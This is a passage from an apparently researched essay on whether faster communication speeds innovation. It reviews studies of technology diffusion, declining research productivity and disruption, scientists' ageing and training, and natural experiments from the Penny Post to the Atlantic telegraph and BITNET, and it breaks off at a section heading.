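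These are associations, and Koschnick does not claim that borrowing caused the innovation. The innovation score is also noisy, and its correlation is only 0.02 with citations of eighteenth-century patents and 0.07 with the number of editions a book went through. Borrowing first became associated with innovation when letters still travelled by horse and sailing ship, so a change in the speed of messages is unlikely to be the main reason. Better science and better contacts between scientists and craftsmen are more likely explanations. Koschnick finds that fellows of the Royal Society and members of the Society of Arts, which encouraged practical invention, borrowed more from other fields. But because he compares titles from the same year, his method would miss any benefit that faster post brought to all authors at once.

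### How long technologies took to spread

Records of how much each country used particular technologies begin around 1800. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries and finds that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. Comin and Hobijn inferred the adoption dates from the shape of later growth. Use of a technology tends to rise quickly at first and then more slowly, so a country where growth is still slowing sharply probably adopted it recently. In the 2008 draft, the average delay was 47 years with a standard deviation of 39 years, and delays varied more between technologies than between countries.

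Newer technologies have spread faster than older ones throughout the two centuries, including long before digital networks existed. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries' levels of use converged three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the data to 31 technologies, including digital ones and renewable energy, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026). The average adoption lag fell from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 years for those from after 2000.

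Part of that fall may occur because the newer technologies are so recent, since no country can yet have adopted a technology from 2001 after a lag of 50 years. The newer technologies are also different in kind. A country can start using a website without first laying track, as it must for a railway.

Comin and Mestieri (2018) found in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* that poor countries' lags in adopting technologies moved closer to those of rich countries over two centuries, but that the gap in how intensively the two groups used each technology widened. Fink and colleagues put intensity of use in developing economies at 53 per cent of the level in advanced ones, though they see signs of catching up in technologies from after 2000.

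These lags differ from communication delays. In Comin and Hobijn's model, new methods are available worldwide at once, and countries wait because adopting them costs money. Caballero and Jaffe's estimate of one to two years is closer to the time inventors took to hear of each other's work. Since Volta's day, message delivery time has fallen by a factor of about a million, while Fink and colleagues' adoption lag has fallen by a factor of a little over three.

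### Cheap communication and falling research productivity

Over the past half-century, sending a result to a colleague has become almost free, but each researcher's contribution to growth has fallen. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) measured research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the effective number of researchers, which they calculated as research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers.

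Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, or about 35 per cent growth a year. That rate hardly changed between 1971 and 2014, but sustaining it took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or about 6.8 per cent a year, halving roughly every ten years. The exact factor is uncertain because firms also spent some of their research money on other goals, such as chips that use less power.

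Bloom and co-authors also found that research productivity fell in medicine and in work on crop yields. Across the US economy, research effort rose by a factor of 23 between the 1930s and the 2010s, while research productivity fell by a factor of 41, or about 5 per cent a year. Progress continued because there were so many more researchers.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) found another kind of decline in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*. Like the scale in Li and colleagues' study, their disruption index depends on whether later authors cite a paper instead of the work it built on (a score near 1) or cite both (a score near −1). Across 45 million papers, the average score fell by between 92 per cent (social sciences) and 100 per cent (physical sciences) from 1945 to 2010. Scores for patents fell by 79 to 92 per cent from 1980 to 2010. The number of highly disruptive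 papers and patents stayed about the same each year, so the average fell because the number of less disruptive ones grew. Park and co-authors suggest that researchers now draw on a narrower range of earlier work.

In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) disputed the size of the fall. They pointed out that some database entries have no references, often because nobody recorded them. Later authors can't cite missing references, so any such paper that is cited automatically scores 1. These entries make up a larger share of the older records, and Holst and colleagues attribute the decline to them. Park and co-authors replied in 2025 that a significant decline remained when they excluded these papers and used the dataset and index their critics preferred.

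Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) also argue in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* that reference lists have become longer, which makes later authors more likely to cite both a paper and its sources. Easier communication may have contributed to this, since a paper is far easier to find and cite online than in a distant library. Better communication could therefore lower the index even if research were just as original. Bloom and co-authors' results don't depend on citations, so they are stronger evidence that progress now takes more research effort.

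### Did communication do little, or hide a steeper fall?

One reading of this record is that communication matters little, because it improved enormously and research productivity fell anyway. Another is that ideas became harder to find even faster than the figures suggest, and better communication made up for part of it. Suppose that growing difficulty lowers research productivity by d per cent a year and communication raises it by c per cent a year. The US data give only the difference:

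d − c ≈ 5

This equation is consistent with a difficulty of 5 per cent a year and no help from communication, or with a difficulty of 8 per cent a year, of which communication offsets 3 percentage points.

The delay model from growth theory limits the size of one part of c. In the φ = 1 example, removing a delay of a year and a half produces a one-time gain of about 4.5 per cent in what each researcher achieves, which would offset about one year of the US decline. Even cutting the delay from 20 years to one would offset only about seven years of the roughly eighty-year decline. So if communication has been offsetting a much steeper decline, it can't have done so mainly by delivering results sooner.

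Better communication could have done more by helping researchers find and absorb the right work, and the series allow for a wide range of such effects. In Nunn and colleagues' high-information model, progress rises only with the square root of the number of researchers because they spend time catching up. Applied loosely to chips, the model implies that 18 times as many researchers should have made progress about 4.2 times as fast. The pace stayed the same, which would mean that each advance was worth about a quarter of what it used to be. If better communication also let researchers absorb each other's work four times faster, progress should have been about 8.5 times as fast, so the value of each advance would have fallen by twice as large a factor. If catching up took no time, the value would have fallen by the full factor of 18. All three cases fit the same Moore's law data.

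A longer series wouldn't establish whether faster communication causes faster technological progress. Communication, education, research spending and the number of scientists have all risen together for two centuries, and causation may also run the other way, because richer countries can afford more cables and laboratories. Totals for the world or for one country also lack the comparison group that a natural experiment provides.

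## Does progress wait for a new generation?

National totals also don't show how new knowledge replaces old. A country's technology could improve because its scientists and engineers keep learning, or because they retire and people who learned different things take over. If progress came mainly from this turnover of people, the length of a human generation would limit its pace, and faster communication would make little difference.

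Human generations could hold back progress because new researchers need years of training, established researchers may resist new ideas, and senior people keep posts and money until they leave. A simpler first test is whether the things people make change faster than they could if progress had to wait for a new generation.

### How fast artefacts change

Perreault compared 573 rates of change in archaeological artefacts, such as the width of stone points and the thickness of pots, with 503 rates of change in animals' bodies. He measured both in darwins, a unit of proportional change. If a measurement goes from x₁ to x₂ in t million years, the rate is

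(ln x₂ − ln x₁) / t

Stone points that widen from 20 to 21 millimetres over a century change at about 490 darwins. The darwin measures proportional change, so it can be used to compare how fast stone points and finches' beaks change.

The artefacts changed faster on average, at 4,709 darwins compared with 3,187 for the animals. But measured rates depend on the time between measurements. Over a thousand years, pots may get thicker and then thinner again, so much of the change cancels out. In Perreault's fitted line for artefacts, change measured over ten years looks about 16 times as fast as change measured over a thousand. The gaps between dated objects are shorter in recent periods, which is part of the reason technology seems to accelerate towards the present.

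Perreault therefore compared artefacts and animals over equal intervals. Over one year, artefacts changed about one and a half times as fast as animals. Over a thousand years, a typical artefact measurement changed by 42 per cent and a typical animal measurement by 6 per cent. Some of the animals live for only months, so he also calculated the change per generation, using 20 years for humans and leaving out fossils. Artefacts changed faster at every interval, including intervals shorter than a human generation.

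So the way people make things can change well within one generation. But these rates measure change rather than improvement, and a wider stone point isn't necessarily a better one. Archaeologists often can't tell a rapid change of habits from the arrival of different people. Perreault used only objects from populations that seem to have stayed in one place, which may have left out some of the fastest changes.

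A 2020 study by Lambert and co-authors complicates the result. They measured change in novels, medical articles, 2,210 car models and 17,094 songs from the American charts of 1960 to 2010. Scientific American reported their finding that modern culture changes at about the same pace as many animal populations. Perreault objected, in Inside Science, that those animals have generations of about a year. A species that bred as slowly as humans would change far more slowly, so culture that matches the animals' pace is still changing faster than human generations would allow. Armand Leroi, one of Lambert's co-authors, said computers would almost certainly turn out to change very fast. But the songs and cars come from an age of telephones and broadcasting, and their modest pace suggests that fast communication doesn't by itself make culture change quickly.

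### Resistance to new ideas

Tools can change quickly even if scientists rarely change their minds. Max Planck, the physicist who began quantum theory, wrote that a new scientific truth becomes accepted because "its opponents eventually die, and a new generation grows up" with it. People often shorten this to "science advances one funeral at a time".

Studies of famous controversies give little support to Planck's view. One, described in Hektoen International, found that older geologists accepted plate tectonics earlier than younger ones. Another followed the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859 to 1869 and found that age had no influence on whether they accepted evolution. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) suggests that such cases are unusual, because scientists lose a lot by ignoring a revolutionary idea once it has emerged.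 Resistance might matter more in everyday research, where the evidence is less dramatic.

The evidence is mixed. *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026) describes a study by Haochuan Cui and colleagues of 12.5 million scientists who published between 1960 and 2020. As the scientists' careers went on, their papers combined earlier work in more unusual ways but scored lower on disruption. The average age of their references rose by about a month with each year of their careers. The paper a scientist cites most often typically came out two years before that scientist's first publication (Pittwire, 2026).

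A month a year adds up to only two and a half years over a 30-year career. Scientists can also cite older work while keeping up with newer work. *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008) found that professors' references grew steadily older from about age 41. But *How are academic age, productivity and collaboration related to citing behavior* (2012) found that senior authors cite more old foundational work, generally without falling behind their juniors. These findings can both be true because adding a few classics raises the average age of a reference list even when the author still reads the latest papers.

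The disruption scores are harder to interpret. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) also found that they fall with career age, but concluded that the index may mostly capture generalisation rather than the founding of new lines of research. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* avoids this problem by looking for new ideas in the text of nearly all biomedical articles since 1946. It found that younger researchers were more likely to build on new ideas. Papers with a young first author and a more experienced last author were the most likely to do so, which suggests that progress can come from generations working together as well as from one replacing the other.

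Age may also matter less than staying in one field. Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, modelled the number of fields F in which a scientist has worked as growing with the number of papers N:

F ∝ N^β

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon had a β of 0.72, so ten times as many papers meant about five times as many fields, compared with only 1.7 times as many for a specialist physicist with a β of 0.23. Lin and colleagues followed 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years. Disruption fell with age in every group, but the quarter with the highest β were about as likely to write a highly disruptive paper late in their careers as the quarter with the lowest β were at the start of theirs. These generalists publish less and have become rarer. The comparison relies on the same disputed index, and people who keep changing fields may have been more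 original to begin with.

Faster communication can shorten resistance to a new idea when people reject it because they haven't seen the evidence, but it can do much less when they are attached to familiar work. An older and a younger scientist in the same department can read a new journal on the same day, so slow delivery is unlikely to explain why they cite different papers.

### When a leading scientist dies

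Azoulay and colleagues tested whether Planck's remark holds for everyday research in the life sciences. From a list of 12,935 elite scientists, they took the 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Their average age at death was 61.

To identify the papers in each scientist's field, the researchers started with those from the last five years of the scientist's life that listed the scientist as last author, the position life scientists reserve for the head of the laboratory. For each of these papers, they used a similarity tool in the PubMed database to find others on the same topic, and they counted the resulting cluster as a subfield. One subfield started with a 1998 paper on how yeast forms spores, from the laboratory of Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003. The tool found 72 related papers, some by people he may never have met.

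Azoulay and colleagues compared 3,076 subfields that had lost a leading scientist with 31,142 subfields built in the same way around scientists who were still alive. They matched the starting papers by journal, year, number of authors and citations, and the scientists by age. Publication trends in the two groups were similar until the leading scientist died.

Relative to the comparison group, papers by the dead scientist's former co-authors then fell by 20.7 per cent, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. Within five years the increase had offset the decline. The newcomers' work was also unusually influential. The number of their papers in the top 1 per cent by citations rose by about 38 per cent, while the number in the bottom quarter hardly changed.

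This supports only part of Planck's remark. Fields become more open when a leading scientist dies, but the people who move in are mostly outsiders from other fields and not necessarily a new generation. First-time authors wrote only about 1 per cent of the related papers. The newcomers worked on the subfield's main topics and drew on more recent research, but they did not radically overturn the subfield. If outsiders' work rises by 8.6 per cent after a death, more than nine-tenths of it would have happened anyway.

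The fall in papers by co-authors shows that a field also loses something when a scientist dies, perhaps including tacit knowledge the scientist had not yet passed on. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields organised very differently, such as particle physics with its huge teams.

### Control of posts and money

Leading scientists' control of grants and journals can't explain much of why outsiders stayed away, because only three of the 452 sat on grant panels of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, in the five years before their deaths, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders were reluctant to challenge someone so eminent. Outsiders' papers rose by about 13 per cent after the death of a scientist with more citations than the median. After the death of a less cited one, they rose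 by about 4 per cent, which could have been chance.

Surviving colleagues may control a field more directly. After the death of one of the more cited scientists, outsiders' papers rose by about 14 per cent where few or none of the scientist's collaborators had recently served on an NIH panel, and showed no clear rise where more of them had. The two groups of fields may differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive evidence of gatekeeping.

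Retirement rules offer another test. In 1994 American universities lost the power to make professors retire at 70, and Cui and colleagues argue that this made American science older and slowed its renewal. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) disputes this because France, Germany and Switzerland still make professors retire, but their science is no more disruptive than that of the United States. Countries also differ in funding and immigration, which could hide an effect of retirement rules or make one appear where none exists.

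Faster communication can help researchers get around gatekeepers, for instance by letting them post a paper online before an editor has accepted it, but it can't open up professorships or increase grant budgets. Better tools might shorten the wait for a senior position. The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* reports that scientists who use AI become research leaders 1.4 years earlier than those who don't, though this may be because ambitious scientists are more likely to use it.

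### The burden of knowledge

Even in a field that is open to new ideas and has plenty of jobs, newcomers must first learn what their predecessors discovered. A firm can hand over a machine in a day, but people are born knowing almost nothing and learn at a limited speed. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, Benjamin Jones (2008) argues that as knowledge accumulates, each generation of inventors has more to learn than the one before. (He is not the Charles Jones whose growth models appear above.) Inventors can respond by training for longer, or by specializing more narrowly and working in teams.

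He found signs of both in American patents. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 in 1999. Age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade among people who first appeared in the records after 1985, when they were between 25 and 35. The likelihood that an inventor working alone would switch fields between one patent and the next fell by about 6 per cent per decade. The ages come from a public birthday website, which had matches for about 56,000 inventors, who were not a random sample.

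The age at first patent was nearly the same in every field, usually about 29, even though some fields require far more learning than others. Jones argues that this is because people would avoid a field that required much longer training for the same income. Fields with more to learn therefore divide into narrower specialities and use larger teams. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices.

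Benjamin Jones's *Age and Great Invention* (2008) expresses the relationship as

E = bD

where E is time spent training, b is the breadth of what a person learns, and D is the distance to the frontier, meaning how much there is to learn before doing original work. If people train 5 per cent longer but cover a field 5 per cent narrower, D has grown by about 10.5 per cent (1.05 / 0.95). Longer training alone could have other causes, such as a need to impress funders, but longer training for narrower expertise is harder to explain without a growing body of knowledge.

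The same paper covers 547 Nobel Prize winners and 286 great inventors, whose average age at their great achievement rose by about six years over the twentieth century. Part of this rise came from the ageing of the whole population, which Jones separated from changes in careers using American census data. He estimated that the age at which great innovators became active in research rose from about 23 in 1900 to 31 in 2000, and that they did not become more productive later in life to make up for it. By his estimate, the later start cut an innovator's lifetime potential by about 30 per cent, which would explain nearly half of the century's fall in output per researcher.

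The world wars provide a natural experiment on whether scientists can skip training. Future Nobel winners who were between their first and final degrees when either war began received their final degree about two years later than others, because they had to make up the lost training. The Second World War also delayed their great discoveries by two to three years, but the First World War had little such effect.

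Physics was an exception to the rising ages. In the early twentieth century, its future Nobel winners finished their doctorates and made their discoveries at increasingly young ages, until the trend reversed in the late 1920s. Jones links this to quantum mechanics, which replaced so much older theory that young physicists could reach the frontier quickly. Paul Dirac did his major work at 26. So some of the advantage Planck saw in a new generation may have come from having less to learn rather than from more open minds. Inexperience may help in other fields too. *Beginner's Charm* (2025) found that teams with a higher share of first-time authors tend to write more disruptive papers, whatever the field or team size.

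Specialisation has continued since the web arrived. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026) examined 47,959 articles from six fields and estimated that team size grew by 37 per cent between 2010 and 2022, while the range of topics in each paper narrowed slightly. Generative AI spread after 2022, but the study found no systematic departure from earlier trends up to 2025.

Faster messages reduce the time students spend waiting for books, papers and answers, but not the time they need to understand a difficult theory or practise a technique. The age at which great innovators began their careers rose by eight years over the century that brought air mail, cheap telephone calls and e-mail, though it might have risen more without them.

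Those eight years are several times longer than the one to two years that Caballero and Jaffe estimated for an idea to reach other inventors. Longer training leaves each person with fewer years for research, but it doesn't delay every new idea by eight years, because people who have already trained can use a result as soon as they understand it. It delays an advance only when that advance needs skills that no established researcher has or is willing to learn. Every generation of people has to repeat the training, whereas engineers can copy an AI model once they have trained it.

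## Natural experiments with post, telegraph and wartime isolation

Faster mail may help scientists who have already trained, though it can't shorten the training itself. Economists have used natural experiments to measure how much it helps. One was Britain's introduction of the Uniform Penny Post in 1840, which replaced a complicated list of charges with a single one-penny price for an ordinary letter.

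Hanlon, Heblich and colleagues (2022), in *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, used this reform to test whether cheaper letters led to more exchange between scientists and more invention. Britain suited this test because people had few other ways to communicate over long distances. The telegraph arrived in 1844, but railways used it mainly for signalling, and the public began sending telegrams only in the mid-1850s.

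### One price for every distance

Before 1840 the price of posting a letter depended on the number of sheets and the distance it travelled, and the recipient usually paid. The table shows some of these prices for a single sheet.

| Distance along the post roads | Old price | Saving at one penny |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 miles | 4 pence | 3 pence |
| 50 to 80 miles | 8 pence | 7 pence |
| 120 to 170 miles | 10 pence | 9 pence |
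| 230 to 300 miles | 12 pence | 11 pence |

A single low price therefore saved distant correspondents much more than near ones, which lets researchers compare the two groups. If every letter had become cheaper by the same proportion, they could only have compared Britain before and after 1840. The effect of cheaper post would then have been hard to separate from that of the railways, which were spreading across the country in the same years.

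Before the reform, a three-sheet letter from London to Edinburgh cost 39½ pence, or 10 to 20 per cent of a professor's daily wage. The reform cut this to 2 pence. The number of letters had barely changed during the 1830s, but it doubled from 73 million in 1839 to 151 million in 1840 and reached 312 million by 1850.

Hanlon and colleagues also estimated how strongly price affected letter-writing before the reform, using a count of letters sent to London from 579 towns during one week of January 1838. Postage rose in steps with distance, so a town 81 miles from London paid a penny more than a town 79 miles away. Among the 98 towns closest to a step, 1 per cent higher postage went with about 1.5 per cent fewer letters. This estimate allows for the letters that members of Parliament and officials could send free, which indicate how much contact a town had with London regardless of price. It is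 imprecise because 98 towns is a small sample.

John Henslow, Charles Darwin's friend and mentor, sent out 100 copies of instructions for an agricultural experiment that farmers in Suffolk could carry out together. In 1843 he told Rowland Hill, who had led the campaign for the penny post, that he could never have kept up the resulting correspondence without it. Henslow had reason to be generous when writing to Hill, but his example shows how cheap postage could allow research that needed many people in different places.

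### Locating the scientists

To measure knowledge flow, Hanlon and colleagues collected citations from the *Philosophical Transactions*, the Royal Society's journal, which covered every branch of science. They used all 443 articles from 1830 to 1849, a decade on each side of the reform.

Authors at the time cited people by printing a surname in capitals and describing the person's work, published or not, instead of listing references as modern scientists do. Research assistants therefore had to identify each person, using sources such as the Royal Society's directory of fellows and the *Oxford Dictionary of National Biography*. They then looked for the person's address in the year of the article, using biographies, the 1841 census, trade directories and surviving letters. For example, they used a biography to place the anatomist Richard Owen at the Hunterian Museum in London.

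Authors living in Britain wrote 389 of the articles. The team located the cited scientist for 2,587 of these authors' citations to living people, about 99 per cent of the total, and 1,251 of those were to people in Britain. It matched each person to one of 618 post offices and traced the route between each pair of offices along the old post roads to find the price of a letter between them before 1840.

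A citation doesn't prove that two scientists wrote to each other, since one might have read the other's work in a journal or heard of it from a colleague. Cheaper post could increase citations by helping authors learn of work done far away or by letting them discuss their own research with more people before publishing it.

### Comparing one pair of towns with another

Citations between two distant towns might rise after 1840 for reasons unrelated to the post, such as scientists in one town publishing more or a scientist in the other becoming famous. The invented figures below show how comparing pairs of towns can allow for both. Town C is near A and far from B, while D is near B and far from A.

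| Citing town and cited town | Distance | Citations in the 1830s | Citations in the 1840s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cites C | Short | 20 | 16 |
| A cites D | Long | 5 | 8 |
| B cites C | Long | 5 | 6 |
| B cites D | Short | 20 | 12 |

In the 1830s A's authors cited D a quarter as often as C, and in the 1840s half as often. Over the same period B's authors went from citing D four times as often as C to twice as often. A simple explanation for both changes is that distance had become less of an obstacle, although total citations fell from 50 to 42. If the reason were that D's scientists had become famous, B's authors should also have turned towards D.

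Hanlon and colleagues use a statistical model to make this comparison across all the pairs of towns at once. The model allows for how much each town's authors cited others in each decade and how often others cited each town's scientists. In its stricter versions, it also allows for anything about a pair of towns that stayed the same over time, such as the distance between them. They left out citations between scientists who both lived in London, because those scientists could easily meet.

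In the 1830s, 1 per cent higher postage between two towns was associated with about 1.20 per cent fewer citations. After the postal reform, this effect shrank by 0.83 percentage points, or about 70 per cent, to about 0.36. The researchers conclude that the reform removed about that share of the decline in citations associated with distance-based postage, and they think the rest reflects other effects of distance.

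The 70 per cent figure is imprecise. Even if we treat the 1830s penalty as known exactly, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share removed runs from about 14 to 100 per cent. The stricter versions give somewhat larger effects, but the main one uses only 345 observations because most pairs of towns had no citations in either decade.

Another difficulty is that some of the 70 per cent may be due to railways, which let scientists visit each other. Like the penny post, railways eased contact between distant towns more than between neighbouring ones, and the citation model has no separate measure of how much they cut the cost of travel between each pair of towns. Even so, the results are good evidence that the cost of contact had been limiting the exchange of scientific knowledge.

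### Letter market access and patents

More citations need not mean more technology, particularly since many articles in the *Philosophical Transactions* were about subjects such as meteorology and zoology. Hanlon and colleagues therefore also studied patents. A patent belongs to one town and not to a pair, so they needed a single number for how much each town gained from the reform. They called it letter market access and calculated it by adding up a town's opportunities to write to every other town:

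letter market access = sum of A × d^(−γ) × c^(−η)

where

- A is how many letters the other town tends to attract, based on its population and its access to other population centres;
- d is the cost of travelling there, which matters because people are less likely to know anyone in a place that is hard to reach;
- c is the postage;
- γ (gamma) and η (eta) measure how strongly travel costs and postage discourage letters. The estimates from the 1838 letters were about 1.3 and 1.5.

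Suppose a letter from one town to any of its possible correspondents used to cost 4 pence, and from another town 12 pence. With η = 1.5, a penny post multiplies the first town's access by 4^1.5, or 8, and the second town's by 12^1.5, or about 42. If letters help inventors, patents should rise more in the second town.

The comparison covers 349 towns in England and Wales and allows for each town's population, distance from London and access to other places by road, water and rail. Towns whose letter market access improved by one standard deviation more had about 8 per cent more patents in the 1840s than they otherwise would have. When Hanlon and colleagues compared only towns in the same county, the figure was about 12 per cent. They themselves give a smaller effect of 2.2 to 3.3 per cent because they treat the coefficients in their Poisson model as numbers of extra patents, but these coefficients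 measure proportional changes.

The average town had 3.4 patents in the 1830s and 6.2 in the 1840s, so a gain of 8 to 12 per cent amounts to less than one patent per town over ten years. Both estimates are statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, a weaker standard than the usual 5 per cent. Without adjustments for population and other factors, the estimate falls to 3 per cent and could easily be due to chance. Other ways of calculating letter market access raise the estimate to 31 or 48 per cent. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the effect better than its size.

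The comparison also leaves out London, which produced more than half of the patents. Patents covered only some inventions, because the fees in 1830 were at least four times the average output per person in England.

The penny post made letters much cheaper but did not initially make them travel faster. The extra mail led to more frequent deliveries, which probably saved some waiting, but the main change was that people wrote letters they would not have written at the old prices. In the idea production function, this is closer to bringing more people into research than to cutting the delay. The study therefore supports the claim that more contact helps invention, but provides little evidence about what happens when the same message arrives sooner.

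### Opening the post and making it reliable

In 1635, England opened its existing postal network to the public. In *The Rise of the Knowledge Economy*, Cervellati, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2026) studied the effects using about 56,000 letters by roughly 9,000 correspondents from 1570 to 1769. They found that the reform substantially increased correspondence, especially between scholars and professionals. They also found effects on discussion of useful knowledge, based on classifying the contents of about 30,000 letters, and on innovation, based on biographical records.

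Koschnick, however, found that borrowing between science and practical work was associated with innovation only from about 1740, a century after the post opened. So a channel can exist long before the knowledge passing through it is good enough to help. Surviving letters are also an imperfect record, because families and libraries are more likely to keep those of people who became famous.

Melillo, Pascali and colleagues (2026), in *The Republic of Letters and the Rise of the West*, used letters, postal routes and the family trees of aristocrats to trace the spread of the wider European network of scholars who corresponded between 1600 and 1850. Places that joined the network because of these connections had nearly twice as many applied scientists and inventors about three decades after first contact. This delay is roughly one human generation and far longer than a letter took to cross Europe,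 perhaps because a place needed time to train people who could use what the letters contained.

American post offices provide a way to test the effect of reliable mail. In the 1870s politicians often gave postal jobs to supporters, who could lose them when the government changed. The Pendleton Act of 1883 introduced competitive examinations and protected workers from political dismissal. It first applied to post offices in 23 large cities. About 30 more cities joined over the next decade as their offices reached fifty employees, and a presidential order added another 556 cities in 1893.

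Aneja and Xu (2022), in *Strengthening State Capacity*, used this gradual expansion to compare reformed and unreformed offices in over 2,700 cities between 1875 and 1905. Delivery errors fell by about 11 per cent in the reformed cities. The error counts are fairly trustworthy because agents on the mail trains recorded them, so post offices couldn't hide their own mistakes. Mail volume also rose by about 24 per cent where offices delivered letters to people's homes.

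Patents rose by roughly 8 to 11 per cent in reformed cities compared with others. The increase built up over several years, which fits the idea that inventors needed time to use what they learned. When both cities in a pair had reformed, their chance of a joint patent in a given year rose by 3.2 percentage points, while the average chance was 5.7 per cent.

This reform came closer than the penny post to changing how long letters took, since a letter sent to the wrong city arrives late, if at all. But better post could increase patents without spreading new ideas, because it made it easier to send applications to the patent office and to sell products to distant customers. Aneja and Xu also found that the reform raised the share of patents assigned to businesses but not the number of inventors per patent. Part of the effect may therefore come from inventors finding buyers for their ideas.

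The reformed cities were already larger and may have been growing faster. Aneja and Xu got similar results when they compared only cities with similar populations and postal staffs, which reduces this concern but can't remove it. Their 2024 published version focuses on delivery errors and productivity, so the patent evidence comes from their working paper.

### The Atlantic telegraph and the price of cotton

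The Atlantic telegraph of 1866 comes much closer to a pure change in delay. It cut the time news took to cross the ocean from about ten days by steamship to about one day, but did not change the speed of the ships that carried goods. Claudia Steinwender's *Real Effects of Information Frictions* (2018) uses this change to study the cotton trade between New York and Liverpool.

An American merchant who sent cotton to Liverpool had to guess what it would sell for on arrival. Until 1866 the latest Liverpool price he knew was about ten days old, so he shipped too little if demand had risen since then and too much if it had fallen. Steinwender collected daily prices, shipments and news reports from newspapers. Once the transatlantic telegraph was working, the average gap between New York and Liverpool prices fell by about a third and became much steadier. Exports increased on average and responded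 better to changes in British demand.

Faster news alone can therefore change what people do, even when everything else moves at the old speed. But a cotton price is an unusually favourable case, because it is a single number that the merchant already knows how to use and it goes out of date within days. A new chemical method may take pages to explain and weeks to learn, and it remains useful for years. Volta's account of his battery, for example, was as scientifically valuable when it reached London as when he sent it.

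News about invention is sometimes just as urgent, but Steinwender's study measured trade, not research, so it doesn't show how often. A merchant's mistake also shows up quickly in prices, whereas a missed invention usually leaves no record.

### Science cut off by war

The First World War provides the opposite natural experiment, because it separated scientists who had been reading each other's work. After the war, scientists from the Allied countries prolonged the separation by boycotting colleagues from Germany and the other Central Powers. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger (2018) found that after 1914 scientists cited recent research from abroad less often, and that the titles of papers from the two sides became less alike.

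War also disrupts laboratories and budgets, so a general decline in science would not show that isolation was the cause. Iaria and his co-authors therefore compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading research from their own country. After 1914, those who had relied on foreign work published fewer papers in top journals and produced less research that earned Nobel Prize nominations. They also introduced fewer new scientific words, including fewer that later appeared in patents.

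The fall in new words that reached patents links lost scientific contact to technology. Productivity fell twice as much among scientists who had relied on the top 1 per cent of research as among those who had relied on the top 3 per cent. Losing access to a few outstanding results seems to have done more damage than losing access to a larger amount of merely good work. If so, a faster channel is most valuable when it carries the best research, and the total number of messages is a poor measure of its value.

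The war may have harmed some fields more than others for reasons unrelated to foreign research, for example by drawing their scientists into military work. It also stopped visits and conferences as well as journals, so scientists lost opportunities to pass on tacit knowledge in person. The study therefore measures the loss of several kinds of contact over many years. It strongly supports the claim that ideas must travel, but we can't use it to estimate the value of receiving a journal a week earlier.

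### From a town's gain to a country's growth

A reform can help one town more than another and still have almost any effect on the whole country. The table again uses invented numbers, to show three possible outcomes for two towns that would each have produced 100 patents without a postal reform.

| What happens | Town that gains more from the reform | Other town | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
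| Only the first town benefits | 110 | 100 | 5% |
| Inventors move from one town to the other | 105 | 95 | 0% |
| Both benefit, one more than the other | 121 | 110 | 15.5% |

Researchers comparing the towns would find a gap of about 10 per cent in every case. They would need other evidence, such as records of where inventors moved, to tell the cases apart.

After the Penny Post began in 1840, distance had less effect on which scientists in Britain cited each other, but the total number of citations between them fell from 673 in the 1830s to 578 in the 1840s. The *Philosophical Transactions* also published fewer articles, down from 251 to 192. These declines do not show that cheap letters harmed science, because one journal's output depends on many things.

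For patents, by contrast, the statistical model could understate what the reform did for the country. The number of patents per town rose by about 80 per cent between the two decades, and the model attributes only a small part of that rise to differences in letter market access. Other causes surely contributed, including population growth and court decisions that made patents more attractive. But letters also became cheaper to send from every town, and a comparison between towns does not capture any benefit they all shared.

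These studies also cover too few years to separate a level effect from a growth effect. The two would look similar after ten years, and the patent estimates have wide margins of error.

The studies of the post measure invention, but mostly after changes in price, access or reliability. The telegraph study isolates the effect of delay, but on trade rather than invention. E-mail made messages between researchers cheaper and faster. In *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*, Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger (2022) could measure its effect on patents because American universities joined BITNET, an early computer network, at different times in the 1980s.

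## Natural experiments with computer networks and the internet

BITNET began in May 1981 as a link between the City University of New York and Yale. To join, a university leased a telephone line to an existing member and agreed to let a later member connect through its computers. The university's researchers could then exchange e-mail and files, send messages in real time and subscribe to mailing lists on almost 3,000 topics. Organic chemists, for example, had a list for sharing papers and programs and finding collaborators. The network connected 3 universities in 1981, 133 in 1985 and 365 American ones by 1990. It closed in 1996, after members began leaving for the internet.

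This gradual spread let Wernsdorf and colleagues compare universities that had just joined with those that would join later. The comparison is fair only if the date of joining had little to do with which universities were about to invent more. This seems plausible because computing centre directors, rather than scientists, made the decision to join, and because patenting around early and late joiners followed the same trend until the early ones connected.

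Unlike the Penny Post, BITNET made messages faster as well as cheaper. A rise in invention after a university joined could therefore come from the shorter delay or from messages that nobody would have sent by post.

### Patents around connected universities

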